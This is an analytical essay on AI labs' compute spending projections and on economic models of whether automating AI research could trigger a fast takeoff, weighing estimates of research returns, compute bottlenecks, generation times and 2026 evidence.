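OpenAI's projections have also risen. In September 2025, the company expected to spend $350 billion on server rentals through 2030, plus $100 billion on backup servers (*OpenAI projects $100 billion spend on backup servers, The Information reports*, 2025). In February 2026, its target for total compute spending was about $600 billion (Business Standard, *OpenAI expects $600 bn in compute spending through 2030 ahead of IPO*, 2026). A July company presentation listed $856 billion for compute and infrastructure. Stan (2026) cautions in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* that the last two figures may cover different categories.

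The horizon's growth depends on how fast compute grows, so the growth rates implied by the spending totals matter more than the totals themselves. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, testified in May that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, Quartz reported. From that level, spending would have to grow by an average of 64 per cent a year to total $856 billion by the end of 2030, or by 45 per cent a year to total $600 billion.

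Growth probably slows in the later years, which these averages don't show. The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast* cites an earlier 2026 projection that put training costs at $32 billion in 2026, about $65 billion in 2027 and a total of nearly $440 billion through 2030. If the total starts in 2026, training costs double in 2027 and then grow by about 31 per cent a year.

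The table gives the horizon's doubling time for each path. It assumes that price-performance rises 1.5-fold a year, that research compute grows in step with spending, and that horizon growth is proportional to compute growth, with fourfold compute growth giving a doubling every 6.8 months.

| Path | Yearly growth in spending | Yearly growth in compute | Horizon doubles every |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourfold compute growth continues | 2.7-fold | 4-fold | 6.8 months |
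| $856 billion by 2030 | 1.64-fold | 2.5-fold | 10.4 months |
| $600 billion by 2030 | 1.45-fold | 2.2-fold | 12 months |
| Training costs, 2028–2030 | 1.31-fold | 2-fold | 14 months |

The newer figures therefore shorten the forecast delays but don't remove them. Under the $856 billion plan, horizon growth averages about 65 per cent of its old rate, so a milestone due two years after the slowdown would come about one year late. On the training-cost path, the same milestone would come about two years late, compared with almost five at f = 0.3.

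Company projections are an unreliable guide to future compute. OpenAI's projections rose sharply within a year, so the flattening in the 2025 version may have reflected cautious planning for distant years more than any expected limit. But the February target was cut back from the $1.4 trillion that Altman had earlier spoken of committing to computing. The funding is also not yet secure. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 and is on track to use it up by 2028, according to CNA's *OpenAI forecasts cash burn near $280 billion by 2030, FT reports*.

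### Limits on supply

Under the $856 billion plan, OpenAI's compute would grow about as fast as chip sales have, so it could do this without taking a larger share of new chips. Fourfold growth would require a growing share, which the leading developers have some room to take. At the end of 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic together used perhaps 15 to 20 per cent of the world's working AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

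That room could disappear quickly. In Epoch AI's illustration, the two companies together start with 20 per cent of the world's compute and quadruple their compute every year while the world total triples. Their share reaches 40 per cent in two and a half years and about 80 per cent within five. To continue quadrupling after that, the whole industry would have to more than double its capital spending each year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI had begun to accelerate economic growth dramatically.

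Epoch AI has argued that each tenfold increase in compute lengthens the time between starting a project and deploying a product, and that investors unsure of their returns will prefer to expand in steps. It also reports that advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory were bottlenecks in the production of AI chips in 2025.

Financing looks like less of a constraint for now. Epoch AI (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes from Anthropic's case that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. The cloud companies that build most of the data centres have less money to spare. In June, their capital spending was on course to exceed their operating cash flow by the third quarter, according to Epoch AI's *The finances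 of AI*.

A slowdown at OpenAI alone would not necessarily slow the frontier. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI. But both companies have to divide their chips between research and customers. Epoch AI estimates in *The Epoch Brief* (2026) that demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year, while the world's capacity to produce them grows three- to fourfold. If developers give customers a larger share of their chips, research compute will grow more slowly than total compute, and in this model the horizon will too.

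## Fast takeoff when AI does the research

Once AI systems can do the work of AI researchers, every improvement to a developer's software also gives the developer more research labour, even if it buys no chips and hires nobody. The compute-only model of algorithmic progress omits this feedback loop. The main arguments for a fast takeoff depend on the loop, because it can make capability grow quickly without exponential growth in external inputs.

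*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes the loop in two steps. As AI systems get better and faster at research, they enlarge the effective research workforce, which produces better AI systems. Older technologies had feedback too. Better chips, for example, run better chip-design tools. But people still did most of the design work, whereas AI could take over a growing share of AI research.

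### The threshold at r = 1

Let A be software efficiency, the amount of research work that AI systems can do on a given stock of chips. A standard equation from growth economics is

dA/dt = δL^λ · A^(1−β),

where L is research labour and δ is a constant. As before, β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and λ is at most one because researchers duplicate some of each other's work. If L stays fixed, this is the feedback equation with φ = 1 − β, and A grows only polynomially.

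Now suppose AI does all the research. The supply of labour is then the stock of compute, C, times the efficiency of the software, so L = CA. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, substitutes this into the equation and gets

dA/dt = δC^λ · A^(1−β+λ).

The feedback exponent has risen by λ, and it exceeds one whenever λ is larger than β. When compute is fixed, the type of growth therefore depends on the ratio r = λ/β. Growth is hyperbolic if r is above one, exponential if r equals one, and polynomial if r is below one, in which case A grows as t^(1/(β−λ)).

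The parameter r is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input. With r = 1.2, doubling the input multiplies efficiency by 2.3. The developer then has 2.3 times as much AI labour, but the next doubling requires only twice as much research, so it takes less time. With r = 0.8, doubling the input multiplies efficiency by only 1.7, so each doubling takes longer than the last.

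The ratio r = λ/β is easier to measure than λ or β separately. The growth rate of efficiency A is δL^λ A^(−β), which stays constant only if λ times the growth rate of research labour L equals β times the growth rate of A. When efficiency grows at a constant rate, r therefore equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by that of research labour.

In Bloom and colleagues' data, computer chip density grew five times as fast as research effort, so r was 5. Their estimate for the whole American economy gives an r of about 0.3 with λ = 1. Ideas got harder to find in both cases, but they got harder fast enough to put r below one only in the economy as a whole.

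### A toy model and the hardware reply

A simple model makes the case for slow takeoff. Let R be the research done so far, and let the intelligence of the AI system, I, depend on it as I = f(R). The system does the research, so dR/dt = I. If f(R) = R, intelligence grows exponentially. With diminishing returns, f(R) = R^(1−ε), and starting from R = 1, the solution is

I = (1 + εt)^((1−ε)/ε).

Growth is polynomial for any ε between zero and one. Intelligence grows quadratically if f is R^(2/3), linearly if f is R^(1/2), and as the square root of time if f is R^(1/3). If f is a logarithm, intelligence is still below 17 after a million time steps in a simulation. An exponential explosion would seem to require research with no diminishing returns, which would be very unusual for creative work.

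The model leaves out hardware, and adding it moves the threshold a long way. Suppose that AI systems also build the machines they run on. Let K be the number of machines, so that research proceeds at the rate K·f(R), and suppose that reinvested output adds machines at the rate sK·f(R), where s is a constant. Dividing the second rate by the first gives dK/dR = s, so the number of machines grows in step with accumulated research. With f(R) = R^a, the research equation becomes approximately

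dR/dt = sR^(1+a).

Any positive value of a now gives a singularity, so the threshold for a has dropped from one to zero. Even if technology stops improving (a = 0), growth is exponential because machines build more machines.

This version assumes that neither human labour nor scarce materials limit how fast machines can be built, though both eventually would. Reinvestment in hardware makes explosive growth much easier to reach, but over years rather than weeks, because chip factories take years to build.

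The toy model's assumption that f(R) = R is the best case is also questionable. Ideas that each raise efficiency by 10 per cent would give far better returns than ideas that each add a fixed amount. Chip density rose roughly as the fifth power of cumulative research effort. With f(R) = R^5, the toy model gives a singularity even without new hardware.

### Similar curves, very different speeds

Even if r is below one, takeoff can be fast. Let k be the growth rate of efficiency at the moment AI takes over the research, and let β = 1. Measured in units of its starting level, efficiency then follows dA/dt = kA^r. For r below one, the time it takes to reach a level A is

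t = (A^(1−r) − 1)/((1 − r)k).

With r = 0.95, the value used for OpenAI in the model of a compute slowdown, growth is polynomial of degree 20. Ten doublings, a 1,024-fold gain, take a time of 8.3/k, where k is the initial growth rate, compared with 6.9/k for an exponential that starts at the same rate.

The result changes if AI replaces only the researchers and the compute for experiments stays fixed. Better software then raises research output only through labour. Labour has a weight of 0.67 in the same estimates, so r falls to 0.67 × 0.95, or about 0.64. Growth then follows roughly t^2.75, and ten doublings take 31/k.

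| Case | Growth in the long run | First doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 1.2 | infinite at 10/k | 0.67/k | 0.36/k | 5.0/k |
| r = 1 | exponential | 0.69/k | 0.69/k | 6.9/k |
| r = 0.95 | polynomial, t^20 | 0.71/k | 0.96/k | 8.3/k |
| Labour only, r = 0.64 | polynomial, t^2.75 | 0.79/k | 7.6/k | 31/k |

The first row uses λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, since λ cannot exceed one. The first doubling takes almost the same time in every row, so an observer could not tell the cases apart early on.

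The initial growth rate, k, matters at least as much as r. If efficiency triples every year, as it has under human researchers, k is 1.1 a year, and ten doublings take 6.3 years on the exponential and 4.6 years on the hyperbola. But a developer that automates research might suddenly have far more labour. With r = 0.95, ten times as much labour makes k almost nine times as large. Growth is then polynomial, but the ten doublings take about ten months, much less than on a hyperbola that starts at the human pace.

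A large initial jump helps much less when compute for experiments limits progress. In the labour-only case, the same tenfold increase in labour multiplies k by 4.3, and ten doublings still take 6.6 years. Whether takeoff is fast therefore depends on the size of the initial jump and the bottlenecks, as well as on whether r is above the threshold.

### The case for an explosion

In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) rests the argument on what he calls the proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If each system can design a successor 10 per cent more intelligent than itself, intelligence rises a hundredfold in 49 generations. Chalmers supports the thesis by pointing out that fairly small differences between people, such as those between most people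 and Alan Turing, who helped to invent the computer, seem to make large differences in what they design.

The thesis is, in effect, a claim that returns don't diminish from one generation to the next. It also doesn't specify how long a generation takes. The 49 generations would take about four years at one a month, or 49 years at one a year.

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky looks for historical evidence on returns. Human brains are about four times as large as chimpanzee brains, and humans can do vastly more. Natural selection produced this difference without exponentially growing effort, which suggests that returns to better cognition did not diminish steeply along that path. A sceptic can answer that humans owe much of their advantage to accumulated culture, so the comparison overstates what larger brains achieved on their own.

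His argument from Moore's law is stronger. The engineers who kept improving chips had brains that ran at the same speed throughout. If they had run on the chips they designed, each doubling of speed would have made the next one come sooner. The chip data support him, because an r of 5 is far above the threshold. It is still unclear whether AI software has similar returns.

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) compares the pace of efficiency gains in several fields with the growth of research input and puts r between 1 and 4. *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) and *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) give later estimates, and *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) gives an earlier one for chess programs. Tadepalli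 collects the estimates from all four papers.

| Source | Field | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | several | none given | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Erdil and colleagues | computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |

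Most central values are above one, but most of the ranges extend below it. Tadepalli's own estimate is 1.07, with an interval of 0.45 to 2.52. He divides an efficiency growth rate of 0.92 a year, in natural logarithms, by a growth rate of 0.86 for the staff of AI laboratories. The four sources he pools for efficiency growth imply very different values of r. The fall in the compute needed to run models at a fixed score on a science test gives 1.36, while the low estimate, which excludes gains that depend on the size of the training run, gives about 0.1.

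Research input is hard to measure too. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) count experimental compute as well as staff and assume that research input triples every year. If efficiency also triples every year, r is one. They cite one estimate that efficiency grows tenfold a year across the whole process of building a model, in which case r would be about 2.1.

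These figures all concern software alone. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model a network of sectors in which progress in one speeds up research in others. Growth then accelerates if the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of feedback strengths exceeds one, so feedback loops that would each fizzle out alone can together sustain acceleration.

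Burtsev (2026) shows in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* that the same mathematics applies to competing laboratories. Suppose an improvement at either of two laboratories leads to 0.7 further improvements there through the laboratory's own research, and 0.4 at the other through shared tools, publications and staff who change employers. Neither laboratory can sustain acceleration alone, because 0.7 is below 1, but the two can together, because each improvement leads to a total of 1.1 more.

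### Thorstad's objections

David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that hyperbolic growth would need much stronger evidence than its supporters have given. Genewein and colleagues cite him when they call sustained hyperbolic growth a strong assumption. Thorstad points to ideas getting harder to find, bottlenecks and physical limits. These are good reasons to doubt that a value of r measured today will hold through many doublings. They do not refute the case for r above one, because r already includes the difficulty of finding ideas, and a growth spurt can be very large before it meets a physical limit.

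Thorstad also argues that intelligence has risen far more slowly than the hardware behind it. The number of transistors on a chip has risen about 33-million-fold, but no one would say computers are 33 million times as intelligent. If intelligence grows much more slowly than its inputs, even rapid growth in hardware or software might bring only modest gains in intelligence.

One reply is that the comparison needs a ratio scale for intelligence, and none exists. On a logarithmic scale, 33-million-fold growth in hardware is 25 equal steps, one for each doubling, and that could be a lot of progress. The model with L = CA avoids this problem because doubling efficiency lets a developer run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, however one measures their intelligence.

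One weakness of the reply is that it treats quantity as a substitute for quality. Tadepalli gives the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of the first GPT models at OpenAI. The standard model implies that a large enough group of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford, which is hard to believe. If quantity can't replace quality among AI systems either, a vast number of copies may get stuck on problems that only a more capable system could solve, and Thorstad's objection regains much of its force.

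Ord argues that a model in which A means efficiency describes an explosion of labour, not directly of intelligence. He regards the model as something of a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on making their successors more intelligent. But he adds that even unlimited effective compute might not produce competence in fields without a clear way to score answers, because much recent progress has come from training on tasks that a program can check.

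### Compute as the bottleneck

AI researchers need chips to run their experiments as well as to run themselves. How much this matters depends on how easily labour can replace compute. If the two substitute as in the labour-only case above, extra labour always helps, but r falls by a third. If they substitute less easily, extra labour can raise output only up to a limit. For example, with the same weights and an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, unlimited labour would only triple research output. If each experiment needs a fixed amount of both, extra labour adds nothing once the chips are fully in use.

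Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity from changes in the relative prices of labour and compute. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive, and Tadepalli notes that the estimates range from no substitution to easy substitution. One difficulty is that researchers may need larger experiments as the largest training runs grow. If so, a developer could own many more chips than it did five years ago and still run only a few useful experiments.

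Supporters of an explosion can reply that better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs. If that compute halves, the same chips can run twice as many experiments, so efficiency raises the supply of experiments along with the supply of labour. That would restore r to its full value of λ/β. AI researchers might also choose their experiments better. The reply is persuasive for experiments of a fixed size, but much less so if researchers have to test each new idea at the scale of the largest models.

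Algorithms that work best in large training runs pose a similar problem. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where T is training compute. Better algorithms raise A, but this helps only until A reaches T, after which capability stays at T² until the developer gets more compute. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest, however, that researchers may have found such algorithms because they expected compute to keep growing. With a fixed stock of chips, AI researchers would have reason to look for improvements that work at the scale they have.

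A bottleneck can also lie within the software. Suppose training consists of two processes, and AI can improve only one. If each initially uses half the compute, even an infinite improvement in that one only halves the total. Cunningham and colleagues expect growth spurts in which AI quickly improves the parts of training where results are easy to check, then has to wait for progress on the rest. One component they mention, the code that runs calculations on chips, could at most double in efficiency if it is now at 50 per cent of its maximum.

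### How long each cycle takes

In a differential equation model, an improvement speeds up research immediately. In practice, a developer has to design, train and test a new system before it can help build the next one. Ord calls this delay the generation time and shows that it has a large effect on the most extreme forms of growth.

If the generation time has a minimum, only a finite number of generations fit into any finite period. Each generation adds a finite amount, so capability cannot become infinite at a finite date, however large r is. A singularity requires generation times to shrink towards zero quickly enough for their sum to be finite. In a model by Ray Solomonoff, AI researchers run on the chips they improve, and each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes two years, infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Ord thinks it very unlikely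 that real generation times could keep shrinking like this. Training a model takes months, and developing a successor to today's chip-making technology could take decades.

Growth can still be faster than exponential without a singularity. The equation dA/dt = A² gives hyperbolic growth in continuous time, but double exponential growth when generations have a fixed length. Ord considers this kind of growth the default once one takes generation time into account. In the trajectory he finds plausible, growth starts as an exponential at the pace of human research, accelerates while automation shortens the generations, becomes a much faster exponential when they can get no shorter, and eventually levels off.

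Even a mild limit rules out the shortest takeoffs. If a generation takes at least a month and improves efficiency by at most 50 per cent, ten doublings take at least 18 generations, or a year and a half. That is still fast, but it leaves far more time to react than the equations without a delay imply.

Burtsev reaches a similar result with a reproduction number for improvements. This number is a measure of how strongly an AI improvement boosts later research relative to how quickly further progress gets harder. Improvements amplify one another when the number exceeds one, but at a rate no higher than the number's logarithm divided by the length of the cycle. With a reproduction number of 1.5 and a six-month cycle, the effect of an improvement doubles no faster than every ten months, however much research a developer does.

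In Burtsev's basic model, more compute or staff speeds up progress without changing the reproduction number, so rapid progress doesn't prove that a self-sustaining loop has begun. A loop just above the threshold can also look like ordinary progress for a long time.

### Evidence from 2026

Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure how strong the loop is now by calculating what happens when AI gains one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Suppose the gain raises research effort by 15 per cent. If r is one, efficiency eventually rises by about 15 per cent too. Across models, one per cent more effective compute is associated with about 0.065 more ECI points, so the extra efficiency adds roughly one more point, which is enough to repeat the cycle. Acceleration therefore sustains itself if each point raises research effort by at least 15 per cent. By the same estimate, the ten doublings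 of efficiency in the earlier examples would add 45 points, almost twice the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

The estimate of the actual gain starts from February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its first coding agent. At that time, the evidence did not clearly show that AI made engineers faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Between the two releases, Anthropic's staff reported in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point. Reaching the threshold of 15 per cent a point would require about a ninefold gain.

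The fourfold figure is probably too high. It comes from the staff's own impressions, and technical workers in METR's survey put their gains at 1.4 to 2 times. A twofold gain would work out to only 4.4 per cent per point. Faster staff also raise research output less than proportionally, because labour is only one input.

Other uncertainties point the opposite way. If r were 2 instead of 1, the threshold would fall to about 8 per cent, and a 9 per cent gain would exceed it. The average also hides any recent increase. If the whole fourfold gain came with the last eight points, the gain would be 19 per cent a point over that stretch. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain acceleration but is probably getting stronger, and they do not rule out its passing the threshold soon.

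They cite several signs of strengthening. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. When Anthropic compared its models' research decisions with those of its staff, Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64 per cent of the time, up from 50 per cent for models released in 2025. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used by coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. These figures show that AI does much more of the work than before, but they don't measure how much faster research advances as a result, and more code need not mean proportionally better models.

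At 9 per cent a point, the software loop supplies about 0.6 of the feedback that self-sustaining acceleration requires. Cunningham and colleagues show that economic loops add to this, because better AI brings in revenue that pays for more chips and data. These loops would have to supply the remaining 0.4, and they work more slowly because developers have to wait for new chips and data centres.

The overall pace of progress is a more direct test. Anthropic has reported in a system card, the safety document it publishes with a model, that it found no sustained twofold acceleration in its AI progress. In October 2026, METR reported a 1.9-fold speed-up in Anthropic's capability index, with an uncertainty interval that includes a doubling. But the index cannot show how much of the speed-up came from AI systems doing research and how much came from extra chips and staff.

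Tadepalli's calibration, also from October, leaves the question almost evenly balanced. In his model, a fast takeoff requires both AI's efficiency at research and the ceiling set by human-only work to more than double with each doubling of cumulative research. The ceiling rises as AI takes over more tasks. From METR's time horizon and the spread of task lengths in its test suite, he estimates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 per cent of the remaining human-only work.

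At Tadepalli's central values, each doubling of research multiplies efficiency by 2.1, just above the threshold, and raises the ceiling about 11-fold. Both conditions hold in 49 per cent of his simulations. In another 37 per cent, only efficiency falls short, and in 7 per cent, only automation does. He warns that the 49 per cent is not a probability, because he chose the input ranges to cover the published evidence. His model leaves out experimental compute, which could make an explosion less likely, and AI with better research judgment than any human, which could make it more likely.

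Better data could narrow the range considerably. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty in Tadepalli's simulations, more than all other inputs together. Developers have the records to measure this rate but publish little. Anthropic has sorted its model research into 378 kinds of task and rated how far AI has automated each, but has released only the totals.
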